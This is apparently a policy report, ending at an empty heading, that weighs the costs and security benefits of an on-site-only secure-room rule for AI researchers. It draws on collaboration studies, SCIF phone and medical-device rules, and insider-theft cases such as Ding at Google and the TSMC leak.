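Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav tested whether people think of more ideas in the same room than over video. They randomly paired 602 people, had half the pairs meet in person and half by video, and asked them for creative uses for a product, such as a frisbee or bubble wrap. Andrews (2022) reports in *Thinking Inside the Box* that the in-person pairs came up with 15 to 20 percent more ideas. Brucks and Levav then repeated the test with 1,490 engineers at a multinational telecommunications company, who proposed new products. The in-person pairs again produced about 15 percent more ideas, and raters judged their ideas more original.

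Eye tracking suggested a reason. People on video looked at their partner's face, while people in the same room looked around, and those who noticed more of the objects around them had more ideas. If that explanation is right, a bare, windowless secure room might be a worse place to come up with ideas than an ordinary office, though the experiment did not test this. Brucks recommends turning the camera off during brainstorming, which a company could try before changing work schedules.

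The extra ideas produced in person did not lead to better final choices. Scientific American's *Brainstorming on Zoom Hampers Creativity* reports that the laboratory pairs on video were better at picking their best idea, and that the quality of the engineers' final proposals did not differ between the video and in-person groups. Participants also worked only briefly, with a randomly chosen partner, whereas researchers who have worked together for years can return to a problem many times. Brucks and Levav excluded engineers in Poland who had met in a hotel conference room and who, Medical Xpress (2022) reports, ignored instructions and were preoccupied with the catering. Excluding them is defensible, but the result therefore describes people who followed the instructions.

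Evidence from everyday work is less clear. *Employee innovation during office work, work from home and hybrid work* (Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth, 2024) covers HCL, the information technology company whose output the same researchers had studied earlier. HCL staff can submit ideas that might help the company or its clients through an online portal. The paper compares submissions from more than 48,000 employees during office work, full-time home work and a later hybrid period.

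Employees submitted ideas at the same rate from home as from the office, but clients rated a smaller share of them as good. That share fell by an estimated 18 percentage points from 64 percent in the office period, although the fall was not statistically significant under every way of selecting the reviewed ideas. In the hybrid period, the number of ideas fell 22 percent, from 0.009 to 0.007 per employee per month, with no clear change in quality. The fall was steeper in teams whose members differed more in how many days they came in. Gibbs and colleagues think this was because coordination was harder when some people talked at their desks and others talked online.

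The size of the hybrid effect is very uncertain. After adjusting for a long-term trend and the time of year, the estimated fall is 0.006 ideas per employee per month, which is about two-thirds of the office rate and three times the drop in the raw averages. Everyone at HCL changed arrangements at the same time, so there was no comparison group to show what the trend would have been otherwise. Teams with no variation in attendance, most of which were fully remote, also submitted fewer ideas, so something else may have changed at HCL during those months. The portal also records only a small part of how engineers solve problems, since employees submit an average of one idea every nine years.

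### Research and products across distance

Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, analyzed 20 million scientific papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents from 1976 to 2020. They measured whether a paper disrupted its field or developed existing work by looking at what later papers cited:

D = (papers citing only this one − papers citing both this one and its references) ÷ (all papers citing this one, its references or both)

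Suppose ten later papers are relevant. Five cite only the new paper, two cite both it and its references, and three cite only the references. The score is (5 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.3. A positive score means later researchers mostly treated the paper as a new starting point.

The share of papers with a positive score fell from 28 percent for teams in one city to 22 percent for teams more than 600 kilometers apart, and the share of patents fell from 67 to 55 percent. Most of the gap disappeared when Lin and colleagues compared the same authors and adjusted for field, period, team size and other differences. The adjusted share fell from 20.4 percent in one-city teams to 19.5 percent in scattered ones for papers, and from 58.2 to 56.5 percent for patents. A news report that quotes the unadjusted figures would make distance look several times more harmful than the adjusted figures do.

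According to contribution statements in four journals, the same scientists helped to conceive the research in 63 percent of the papers they wrote with local teams, but in 51 percent of those they wrote with remote teams. Junior scientists were especially unlikely to develop ideas with much more prominent colleagues when the team was remote.

The study counts a team as "onsite" if all its authors were in the same city, which is its main weakness as evidence about an on-site-only rule. Researchers at two universities in Pittsburgh count as onsite, and so would a San Francisco team that never went to the office. The results therefore provide almost no evidence about the effects of ending work-from-home days. They are more relevant to a company that would split a research team between London and California.

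Even that penalty may have ended as tools improved. VoxEU's *Disrupting science* describes a study, which Frey also co-wrote, that followed teams before and after their members moved to different places. Over six decades, a split lowered the chance of disruptive research by about 2 percentage points from an average of 10 percent. After 2010 the effect reversed, and scattered teams did better, perhaps because video calls and shared documents let them draw on each member's local contacts. Lin and colleagues used data from the same source and found a penalty in every period, so the disagreement probably comes from the choice of comparisons in the two studies.

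Research from 2025 and 2026 has not settled how working apart affects the quality of collaboration and ideas. *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact* (Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.6 million scientific preprints. After the pandemic began, scientists worked more with distant colleagues, and their papers received fewer citations in the first year. Venturini and colleagues suspect that the loss of chance meetings lowered quality, but they had no comparison group of scientists who kept working in person. Other changes after 2020, including in the number of papers competing for citations, could also explain the drop.

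Song, Liu and Agarwal (2026), in *Remote Work*, found the opposite for commercial software. They used job postings to identify when iPhone app developers adopted remote work between 2020 and 2023, and compared them with developers that had not yet adopted it. Remote work increased major releases, new features and downloads, and did not raise the share of features copied from other apps. The gains were larger for teams with experience of open-source projects, where people work on separate parts of a program.

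Part of the gain seems to have come from hiring, since teams that went remote grew and added skills. A company like OpenAI, which already requires three office days, has given up most of that hiring advantage, so an on-site-only rule would remove little more of it. An app is also easier to divide into separate parts than an experiment on a new training method, where one person's change can affect everyone's results.

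### Dividing a team between secure and ordinary rooms

Of these cases, the retailer's two-building teams most resemble a team with some members inside a secure room and some outside. Emanuel and colleagues found that a ten-minute walk between teammates reduced feedback as much as being several states apart. Teams met daily, but nobody wanted to walk ten minutes each way for a ten-minute meeting. If one person could not attend in person, everyone joined by video.

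Engineers in the same building exchanged 14.5 percent less feedback if even one member of their team was in the other building. Sixteen teams had sat together until a new hire had to take a desk elsewhere. Feedback among their original members then fell by about 1.7 comments per program relative to teams that stayed together, though that estimate is imprecise.

Suppose two members of an eight-person research team must work outside the secure room until the company finishes vetting them. Of the team's 28 possible pairs, 12 cannot work side by side. The retailer's engineers could read and comment on each other's code from the other building, but these two could not see the protected code at all, so the loss for those 12 pairs would probably be much greater than 18 percent.

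The six insiders could not discuss protected results on an ordinary video call, so they would meet in person without the other two. They might therefore avoid the loss that the retailer's engineers suffered when meetings moved online. But the people outside would often be new hires, who have the most to gain from sitting near experienced colleagues. If vetting took as long as the NRO's 355 days, these new hires would miss almost a year of that training.

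The company could let the whole team in, including people whose tasks need no protection, but then more people would know the secrets. It could instead give new hires unprotected work while they wait, as in the NSA's pilot, and assign a few senior researchers to work beside them. The second option keeps access narrow but takes senior researchers' time that the secure project may need.

Shifts divide a team in a similar way. If the eight researchers split into two groups of four that never overlap, only 12 of the 28 pairs share a shift. A company short of secure desks would lose less by keeping each team on one shift than by splitting every team across both. Some overlap between shifts in the middle of the day would also help teams that depend on each other.

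Secure sites could also make it harder to work with visitors and colleagues from abroad. A professor who spends a month with an AI company, or a researcher from its London office, can normally join a conversation at someone's desk. At a secure site, that visitor might need vetting or an escort, and might see only unprotected work. The studies of distant teams could understate the resulting loss of collaboration, because scientists in different cities could freely share data and talk by video. An encrypted link between two secure sites would restore some of that contact, but only for people with access at both ends.

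Restrictions on sharing information between teams could also cut off contact between colleagues in the same building, but that loss and the delays would result from those restrictions, not from the ban on working from home.

### What a company already working in person would gain

A company gains from an on-site-only rule only to the extent that the rule increases the time teammates spend together. The retailer required three office days, but attendance averaged 1.9. Engineers whose whole team was assigned to the headquarters were near only 27 percent of their teammates on a typical day. An AI company whose researchers all come in on the same three days already brings teammates together much more than that.

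The table shows how much more feedback a researcher might receive if everyone on the team began coming in five days a week. The figures are based on the assumption that the retailer's 18.3 percent gain in feedback is proportional to time together.

| Attendance now | Workdays shared with a given teammate now | Possible increase in feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Five days | 100% | None |
| The same three days for everyone | 60% | 7% |
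| Three days, each person choosing at random | 36% | 11% |
| The same one day for everyone | 20% | 14% |

These increases are probably too high, because the first shared days are likely to help most, as Aksoy and colleagues' trial of one office day a month suggests. A 7 percent increase in comments is also far from a 7 percent increase in research output, and senior researchers would spend some time writing the extra comments.

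The company could get part of the benefit without a secure-site rule. Moving a team from three random office days to the same three days would raise the time two teammates share in the office from 36 to 60 percent of workdays, and everyone would keep two days at home. An estimate of the rule's effect should therefore use a well-organized hybrid schedule as the baseline. If the rule leaves one home day a week for unprotected work, everyone on the team should take it on the same day to keep their office days shared.

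The rule also would not bring colleagues together in the evenings, because few teammates would still be on site when a researcher came back to check an experiment.

A cautious estimate for a company like OpenAI would include no separate first-year gain in output from better collaboration. The Trip.com trial already captured some of the effect of missed conversations on performance reviews and code, so adding a full gain for collaboration would count part of that effect twice. Over several years, better training of junior staff could produce a modest benefit if the company keeps teams whole and retains the people it trains. If the site excludes a quarter of each team, as in the example of eight researchers, the company should plan for a loss.

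## Bans on phones and personal devices and what they do to the working day

Researchers who work in a secure room have to leave their phones outside. They lose working time whenever they go out to check messages, and some who depend on medical devices may have to wait weeks for permission to enter. Nobody appears to have published figures on the lost time, so a company has to start with assumptions and test them.

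### What stays outside the room

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) contains the detailed device rules that put Intelligence Community Directive 705, ODNI's policy on SCIFs, into practice. The rules restrict technology that can record, store or transmit information, such as cameras, microphones, USB drives and radio transmitters. A smartphone can do all three. Its owner could photograph a screen, and an attacker who controlled the phone could secretly switch on its microphone. The rules also require safeguards so that nobody can use a SCIF's ordinary desk phones to listen to the room while the receiver is down.

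The specifications classify devices by risk. In the United States, only low-risk devices may enter a secure facility, so the risk of any other device must be reduced first.

| Risk | Examples | Condition for entry |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Calculators, receive-only radios and pagers | The Accrediting Official may allow them unaltered |
| Medium | Voice-only mobile phones, tablets | Safeguards, such as physically disabling the microphone |
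| High | Smartphones, cameras, devices with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth | Government or contractor property, for official business, with more extensive safeguards |

Smartwatches and wireless earbuds are high-risk because they transmit by Bluetooth. Anyone who brings in an approved medium- or high-risk device must agree that the government may seize it for examination and is not responsible for any damage. One agency's approval does not apply at another agency's SCIFs.

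INSA reported in 2023 that policy on fitness trackers varied by organization and even by building, which confused staff.

### Tighter enforcement since 2018

In 2018, the Defense Department considered banning personal devices from the whole Pentagon. Its review drew attention after a fitness company published a map of users' movements that appeared to reveal the locations of US troops. But Defense Secretary Jim Mattis was mainly worried about recordings leaving secure rooms, according to Stars and Stripes' *Mattis won't ban cellphones from Pentagon*. Officials acknowledged that a full ban would be hard to enforce.

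The department chose a narrower rule, according to a leaked memo described in an *AP report* (Baldor, 2018). People must switch off phones, laptops, tablets and smartwatches and put them in storage containers outside any room where staff handle or discuss classified information. Security staff carry out random inspections, and violators can lose their clearance. Some senior officials may bring in government-issued devices if the camera, microphone and wireless functions can be disabled, but nobody may bring in a personal phone. The more than 25,000 people who work in the Pentagon can still use phones in common areas and in offices without classified information. An AI company could likewise require researchers to give up their phones but let accountants in the same building keep theirs.

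In July 2023, after an airman leaked intelligence documents on the chat service Discord, the defense secretary ordered the department to monitor its SCIFs for electronic devices. Baldor and Copp (2023) reported in *Pentagon plans to protect classified information with tighter controls after documents leak* that the monitoring would include detection equipment. Such equipment can also catch people who forgot to take off a watch.

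A January 2025 memo from the Director of National Intelligence requires all SCIFs in the United States to meet the Directive 705 standard by the end of 2028, according to the Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026). A 2025 update made the standard stricter by requiring radio shielding in the walls, ceilings and doors, according to Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore's *Leasing SCIF Space* (2025), a law firm's advice to landlords and contractors. The firm expects that many existing SCIFs, if not most, will need a complete rebuild.

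Shielding that stops signals from leaving a room also stops them from coming in. An approved wireless device, such as a glucose monitor that sends readings to a relative's phone, could therefore lose contact with anything outside. The shielding is also a reason to plan places for personal calls before construction starts. Stolley and colleagues warn that staff cannot use a SCIF during renovation and that accreditation typically takes 12 to 18 months.

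### Being out of reach

Baldor described Pentagon workers huddled near doorways and in the courtyard throughout the day to make calls or scroll through email. INSA says SCIF staff need to hear from doctors, schools, and caregivers for their children or elderly parents, among others. Its executive vice president, John Doyon, told Federal News Network that he could reach his doctor only through an online portal because nobody seemed to answer the phone.

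A desk phone with an outside line lets a school reach a parent in an emergency, provided the parent has given the school the number and is at the desk. It does not help someone waiting for a message in a medical portal. That person could check the portal on a computer with internet access, unless it sends a login code to the phone in the locker. A receive-only pager, which the specifications class as low-risk, could alert a parent to call home, but the new shielding might block its signal.

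A phone ban is harder on some staff than on others. A researcher with no dependents may be glad to be without a phone for a few hours, while one whose father has dementia may go out every hour to check whether the carer has called, and may have relied on days at home to take such calls. The studies of willingness to pay for remote work do not measure this burden, because they compare working at home with working in an ordinary office, where people normally keep their phones. A raise based on those studies could be too small for the people who most need to stay in contact.

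AI companies would also have to change how they alert staff. If a training run fails at 3 p.m., an engineer whose phone is in a locker won't see an alert sent to it. The company would need alarms on the secure network, which it could test before banning phones.

### Hearing aids, pacemakers and glucose monitors

Staff can't leave a pacemaker in a locker as they would a phone. Chen, O'Donnell and colleagues (2020) warned in *An Invisible Insider Threat* that a growing number of intelligence staff had implanted devices with memory and communication functions, and that the technology had far outpaced security policy.

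In April 2024, the intelligence agencies adopted a common policy, *Electronic Medical Devices*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It covers devices that the Food and Drug Administration has approved or cleared and that can collect, store, send or receive data. Users need approval before they first bring one into a SCIF. At least two officials review each request, including one from security and one who knows about accessibility, and the agency must answer within 30 days. Approval lasts at least a year unless the device is for short-term use.

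If the agency refuses, it has to explain why in plain terms and include unclassified information the user can show a doctor. The user may appeal once and should hear back within 15 days. Fitness trackers do not count as medical devices, but an agency may allow one if a licensed medical provider recommends it in writing. Under the policy, agencies should also accept each other's medical approvals wherever practical.

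The future of the medical device policy is uncertain. In January 2025, the President repealed one of the executive orders the policy cites as authority, as the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes in an amendment to a different directive. The same month, the agencies withdrew their directive on diversity and accessibility, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*. An archived official list, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Intelligence Community Directives*, still includes the medical device policy, under a notice that all such policies are under review. The Rehabilitation Act, which protects federal employees with disabilities, applies whether or not the policy is kept.

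An ordinary product update to hearing aids created a problem for people who already worked in SCIFs. In 2019, manufacturers began adding two-way Bluetooth audio so that users could take phone calls through their hearing aids. The NSA's *Agency, Audiologist Solve Hearing Aid Security Concern* (2024) explains that this feature put a wireless microphone in the room. The agency began refusing requests for these devices, and patients of one military audiologist returned new hearing aids because they could not wear them at work. Some NSA jobs consist of listening to recordings, which staff with hearing loss could not do without a permitted device.

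One manufacturer solved the problem with software that let only an audiologist switch off the two-way function. Users could still stream sound into the hearing aid. In early 2023, more than three years after the feature appeared, the NSA announced that it would allow that company's Bluetooth models after individual approval. The pandemic caused some of the delay. Manufacturers now sell to this market, and Signia's *SCIF-Compliant Hearing Aids* advertises models for secure rooms.

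Nuclear weapons sites have similar rules. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, employees without approval for a device have to find a workspace and tasks outside the secure areas while they wait, according to *MedPED Overview* (Pasqualoni, 2025). Review normally takes up to 30 days. If the laboratory will not approve a subcontractor employee's device, the employee must provide an approved one, or the subcontractor must send someone else who can work in the area.

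The *MEDPED Fact Sheet* for Pantex, a weapons plant in Texas, requires someone with two medical devices and one companion device to submit three forms. The Department of Energy's *Medical Device Review Worksheet* (2024) requires yearly reviews at the department's headquarters and further approval before the user takes the device to another facility. ATARC's *How to Enable the Secure Workforce of the Future* (2024), a working group's guide for federal managers, quotes a nuclear security rule that permits medical devices but bars the phones that many of them pair with. A diabetic employee whose glucose monitor displays its readings on a phone would need a separate receiver or a different monitor.

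An AI company could avoid much of this by testing common devices in advance and using one approved list for all its sites. If 2 percent of 1,000 researchers used a device that needed review, and all 20 waited the full 30 days without being able to work, the one-time loss would be about 430 working days, or 1.7 person-years. Giving them unprotected work while they waited would reduce the loss. The loss to the company is small, but refusing to approve a device could end a researcher's career there. ATARC also warns that separating people from prescribed devices creates health risks and possible legal liability.

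### Phone booths, internet rooms and common registration

In its 2023 paper, INSA proposed soundproof phone booths with outside lines, cell phone zones throughout buildings, phone lockers that staff could reach during breaks, and internet access at desks, in computer rooms or in cafés at the edge of the building. It also recommended that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies all honor a single registration for medical devices. Staff at some sites did not know their own site's policy and had given people wrong information. INSA suggested that some employees might decline to visit a site rather than face a humiliating process.

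Some of the smaller complaints would apply to researchers who work late. Cafeterias at secure sites kept limited hours, many vending machines took only cash, and night staff often had little else to eat. A company can fix that cheaply. INSA also noted that research and development staff constantly need to move data from unclassified networks to secure ones and that the process was inefficient, though that delay is unrelated to phones.

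INSA represents employers as well as individual members, and the council that produced the paper includes people from the contractors LMI and Maxar. They know the problems firsthand but also have an interest in persuading agencies to pay for better conditions, including the bonus INSA proposed for SCIF staff. The paper does not measure how often people leave the room, how long they are gone, or whether phone zones reduce resignations.

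The NSA has tried something similar to the phone booths. Kristina Walter, who led its workforce initiative, said in 2023 that over the previous six months the agency had introduced more "community flex spaces" where employees can make unclassified calls. She gave no figures for their use.

### Thirty-two minutes a day

Suppose a researcher leaves the secure room four times a day to check a phone, and each trip takes eight minutes, including the walk, the locker and the door controls. The trips take 32 minutes, or 6.7 percent of an eight-hour day. The number and length of the trips are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on the building's layout.

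| Trips a day | Minutes each | Total minutes | Share of an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 8 | 32 | 6.7% |
| Two | 8 | 16 | 3.3% |
| Four, to a phone room next door | 3 | 12 | 2.5% |

If 100 researchers each earn $400,000 and their time is worth their pay, losing 32 minutes a day each costs about $2.7 million a year. Cutting each trip to a phone to three minutes would save about $1.7 million of that, so a phone room near the desks could pay for itself quickly.

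The 32 minutes probably overstates the loss, because people in ordinary offices also take breaks and look at their phones. If a researcher would otherwise spend 20 minutes a day on personal messages at the desk, and now reads them during the trips, the added loss is 12 minutes, or 2.5 percent of the working day. But a researcher who takes a trip in the middle of a difficult problem may lose more than eight minutes of work, because it takes time to refocus afterward.

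Fewer interruptions could make up for some of the lost time. If the ban takes 32 minutes out of a 480-minute day, output per minute would have to rise by 7.1 percent to keep daily output the same. If the net loss is 12 minutes, a rise of 2.6 percent would be enough. Neither INSA nor the official documents offer evidence that a phone ban improves concentration that much. Colleagues and messages on the secure network would still interrupt people. A researcher in an ordinary office can already silence a phone and put it in a drawer, so only the extra benefit of having it out of reach should count in the ban's favor.

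A company could test the effects of a phone ban before building a secure facility by asking one team to keep its phones in lockers outside its current office for a few weeks. Door records would show how often people left and for how long, and comparing the team's work with a similar team's would give a rough idea of whether they concentrated better.

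## Whether on-site work reduces insider and espionage risk

An on-site-only rule makes it much harder to steal secrets through a researcher's home computer, or to get hired under a false identity and work from abroad. It does far less to stop a trusted employee from stealing secrets they can access inside the building. How much security the rule adds therefore depends on which of these threats worries the company most.

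No published study appears to compare theft rates among people who work on site and people who work remotely. Such a study would be hard to do because theft is rare and employers often fail to notice it. Suppose one remote employee in 1,000 steals secrets each year, and working on site halves that rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with a conventional statistical test, researchers would have to follow about 47,000 people in each group for a year, far more than OpenAI or Anthropic employs. Employers with the most valuable secrets are also more likely to require on-site work, so a simple comparison could mislead. The available evidence comes from court cases, audits and security specialists' judgment, which are more useful for learning how thefts happen than for estimating how often they happen.

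### Stolen logins and infected home computers

An attacker who steals a researcher's password can try to log in from anywhere. An attacker who infects the researcher's home computer can wait for the researcher to log in and then act as the researcher, which defeats many extra login checks. Neither attack works directly if the protected systems accept no connections from outside the site.

The US Defense Department's experience in 2020 shows that remote access is hard to secure quickly. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Maintaining Cybersecurity in the Coronavirus Disease–2019 Telework Environment* (2021) examined parts of the Army, Navy, Air Force and Defense Logistics Agency. It found that the Army and Air Force had not promptly fixed known flaws in the software that connects home computers to the office network, and that the Navy had left inactive accounts open. Users of the department's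 emergency telework system exchanged an average of 1.65 million messages a day, but no safeguard kept them from storing controlled information on personal computers. The auditors concluded that remote access needs extra protection because it is more exposed to outside attack.

These findings concern weak controls on unclassified networks, not thefts. A company could correct most of the weaknesses by installing updates promptly and closing old accounts, without bringing anyone back to the office. If on-site computers connect to the internet, a researcher can also open an infected attachment as easily on site as at home. Isolating the network would block more attacks of this kind than requiring on-site work.

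### Employees who are not who they claim to be

North Korea has placed workers in remote jobs at US companies by giving them stolen American identities. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, from April 2026, describes one operation that used the identities of at least 80 people to get jobs at more than 100 companies. Helpers in the United States kept hundreds of the laptops that employers had shipped to what they thought were the new employees' homes, and attached devices that let someone overseas control them. The two organizers received prison sentences of nine years and of seven years and eight months.

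Most of the known profit came from wages, but the workers also gained access to source code and other sensitive data. Between January and April 2024, one conspirator took export-controlled files from a California defense contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* (May 2026) covers two more helpers, whose separate schemes affected nearly 70 companies. Theirs were the seventh and eighth such sentences in five months, and the number of undiscovered schemes is unknown.

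A false employee working from China or North Korea cannot walk into an office in San Francisco, so any regular attendance rule would stop this method. OpenAI's three required days and Anthropic's 25 percent would both be enough, provided someone checks that the person who turns up is the person the company hired. An on-site-only rule would therefore add almost no protection against false employees at these companies, except among contractors and staff who never visit. For those people, the company could hold the final interview in person and hand over the laptop at the office. Neither these steps nor an on-site-only rule would catch a spy who lives nearby and has good forged papers.

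### Employees who steal for a new venture or a new employer

The best-documented theft from a leading AI developer took place at Google, which had guards, cameras and badge readers. Linwei Ding, a software engineer there, worked on the software that runs the company's AI supercomputers. According to the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024), Ding copied confidential material into a note-taking program on a Google laptop, turned the notes into PDF files, and uploaded them from Google's network to a personal account. Ding uploaded more than 500 files over almost a year, starting in May 2022. During that period, Ding was negotiating to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up, and later founded another.

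Google noticed another upload in December 2023, and Ding signed a statement claiming to have deleted everything. Google discovered the earlier uploads 19 months after the first one, and only after learning on December 29 that Ding had pitched a company to investors in Beijing. Investigators found camera footage of another employee scanning Ding's badge at the entrance on days when Ding was in China.

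An office attendance rule alone would probably not have prevented this theft, because the laptop could send files to the internet from inside Google's buildings. A secure site with no outside connection would have blocked the uploads. The on-site rule would have helped somewhat by cutting off Ding's access during his trips to China, one of which lasted five months. Even that benefit depends on how the entrance checks identity, because a badge reader accepts whoever holds the badge. The interlocking doors that Thiergart and colleagues propose would let in one person at a time and check more than a card.

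In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding received a sentence of one year less a day, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing the remaining convictions, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The case is therefore good evidence that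 an insider can take AI secrets from a guarded office, but weak evidence about recruitment by a foreign state.

The allegations against Xuechen Li, an early engineer at xAI, follow a similar pattern. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses Li of copying trade secrets from a company laptop to personal storage on July 25, 2025, after selling about $7 million of xAI shares. Li resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI alleges that Li renamed and compressed files and deleted system logs to hide the copying, and later admitted to it in writing. By September 2025, Li faced a restraining order and a criminal investigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

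The complaint does not state where Li copied the files, and the location may not matter. If the laptop could reach personal storage from anywhere, Li could have copied them at an office desk. To stop this, the company would have had to keep the laptop inside and off the internet, or block uploads to outside accounts.

xAI also sued OpenAI, which it accused of encouraging departing staff to steal. A judge dismissed that suit in February 2026 and again in June, this time without allowing xAI to amend it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Two details from the rulings are relevant to a secure site. Two other former employees admitted keeping xAI work chats on their personal devices after they left, Courthouse News reported. A secure site would have prevented that, since protected chats would never have reached a personal phone.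 The judge also held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. Much of what a researcher knows can therefore leave with the researcher, sometimes lawfully, and no building can prevent it.

### Leaks from secure rooms

Two of the most damaging leaks of US intelligence came from people who worked under an on-site-only rule. Edward Snowden, a contractor, copied classified files at an NSA site in Hawaii and gave them to journalists in 2013. Jack Teixeira, an airman at an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts, took secrets from a secure facility and shared them on Discord in 2022 and 2023.

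Working near colleagues should make theft riskier, but only if someone acts on what those colleagues see. Air Force memos that prosecutors filed in court show that Teixeira's superiors twice warned him about his handling of intelligence, after a colleague had seen him taking notes on it, but he kept his access. Snowden's job as a systems administrator gave him access to far more than he needed to read. The NSA's director responded to his leaks by announcing that administrators would need a second person's approval for some actions, which suggests that the agency saw one person's broad access as the main weakness.

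A spy may not need to take documents out of the building. Ana Montes, a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who spied for Cuba until 2001, memorized documents at work and typed them up at home. Nobody can memorize model weights, but a good researcher can remember the main ideas of a new training method. A foreign intelligence service could threaten the researcher's family and get those ideas in conversation after work. The on-site rule would at least prevent anyone from standing over the researcher at home and directing a search of the company's files.

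These cases show that an estimate should not assume the on-site rule eliminates insider theft. They do not show that secure rooms are useless, because many people handle secrets in such rooms and failures become public more often than deterred thefts do.

### What the higher security levels require

RAND's five security levels for model weights require everyone to work on site only at the higher levels. At level 2, RAND would let staff work with weights remotely through an encrypted connection, if they confirm their identity with a physical security key and the weights stay on servers. A stolen password alone would not give an attacker access, but an infected computer could still be dangerous while its owner was logged in.

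Under Level 3, a company can let researchers use the weights in three ways. They can work through software that the security team has checked, run their own code in an environment that limits how much data comes out, or work freely in a room with an isolated network and no outside devices. Only the third requires a secure room. Some research needs that freedom, including work with popular tools for studying a model's inner workings, because those tools give the user full access to the weights. RAND would limit direct access in the room to 50 people, so at a company with 1,000 researchers, an on-site rule for weights alone might cover one in 20.

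Limiting researchers' output can replace a locked room because it slows the copying of a model. RAND suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte of output per researcher per month. At that rate, one person would need about 83 years to copy a 1-terabyte model, and 50 people working together would need 20 months. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief could need only a tenth of the data or less. With a tenth of the data, one person would need about eight years, but 50 could finish in two months, so the company would also have to watch for coordinated copying.

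The same monthly limit does almost nothing to protect know-how, because a 20-page description of a training method takes up about 60 kilobytes as plain text, less than a ten-thousandth of the limit. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways of attacking such secrets, and their highest security level bans remote work on protected know-how.

Level 5 assumes a far stronger attacker, which Thiergart and colleagues compare to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Only people who had passed the company's most thorough vetting could enter the secure area without an escort, and even they could not be there alone. Everyone else would need one of them as an escort at all times. A company worried only about stolen weights and encryption keys might need to meet less of the SCIF construction standard than one that also feared sabotage or the theft of research methods.

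Restricting physical access also limits what people can do with a system. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes level 5 buildings for running finished models in national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Limited connections, fixed software and restricted entry make the design unsuitable for general use. Researchers who change their code every day could hardly work with fixed software.

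Most leading developers were probably some way below these levels in 2025. The speaker in *Security*, a May 2025 talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, guessed that most were finishing level 2 and moving toward level 3. Companies have tightened their security since then, but a developer that still lacks level 3 protections would probably gain more by adding them than by ordering everyone on site.

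### Managed laptops, remote screens and two-person approval

A company can combine several measures that still let people work from home some days. The table compares how each measure would affect the main threats if the company enforced it well.

| Measure | Attack through a home computer | False remote employee | Employee who steals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-managed laptop | Less likely to succeed | Little effect | Harder if the laptop blocks uploads |
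| Remote screen that holds no data | Leaves few files to steal at home | Little effect | Prevents bulk copying, but not photographs |
| Two-person approval | One stolen login is not enough for the most sensitive actions | One false employee cannot act alone | Same, unless the second person helps |
| On-site-only rule | Closes the route through the home | Must appear in person | Ends unobserved access at home, but not copying at work |

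The court cases show the limits of managed laptops. Ding used one, xAI alleges that Li did too, and the false employees used managed laptops that their employers had shipped to them. Disk encryption and updates protect a laptop from outsiders, but to stop an authorized user from taking data, a company has to control what the laptop can send out and have someone examine the alerts.

With a remote screen, the work runs on a central server and the home computer displays only a picture of it. The DoD Inspector General notes that the server usually discards the session afterward, which makes this method useful on personal computers. But a family member or an attacker who controls the home computer could still watch the screen.

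Employees of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, got around such a system by logging in from home and using their phones to photograph confidential files on the company's most advanced manufacturing process, TrendForce reported, citing a Taiwanese newspaper. TSMC's monitoring detected an odd pattern of logins that each lasted exactly three minutes. TechNode's *Three TSMC employees arrested for 2nm tech leak* (2025) reported more than 700 photographs. Some of the material allegedly went to Tokyo Electron, an equipment supplier where a former TSMC engineer then worked. That engineer was sentenced to ten years in prison in April 2026, according to The Online Citizen's *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer 10 years over leak of advanced 2nm chip* (2026).

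Of these cases, the TSMC theft is the strongest argument for an on-site-only rule. Software can block copying, but it cannot detect someone photographing a screen at home with a phone. In a secure room, the thief would have to smuggle the phone in and use it near colleagues. The company might reduce the risk at home by marking each screen with the user's name or limiting how many files a person can open, but neither measure would stop someone from copying a short recipe by hand.

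Two-person approval works best for rare actions with serious consequences. RAND's level 3 requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve every full copy of the weights, and at least two to approve changes to sensitive code. Thiergart and colleagues suggest splitting an encryption key between two people so that neither can act alone. They also reproduce US government guidance to rotate the pairs, which makes it harder for two people to plan a theft. A company could not require a second person's approval each time a researcher reads a document, so this measure protects weights much better than ideas. Colleagues may also be too willing to help, like the person who scanned Ding's badge.

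Together, these measures could give model weights much of the protection of an on-site rule with less burden on staff. They are a poorer substitute when the secret fits on one screen. A company might reasonably let most engineers work through remote screens and require a secure room only for the few projects with the most valuable methods.

### Whether resentment and turnover add to the risk

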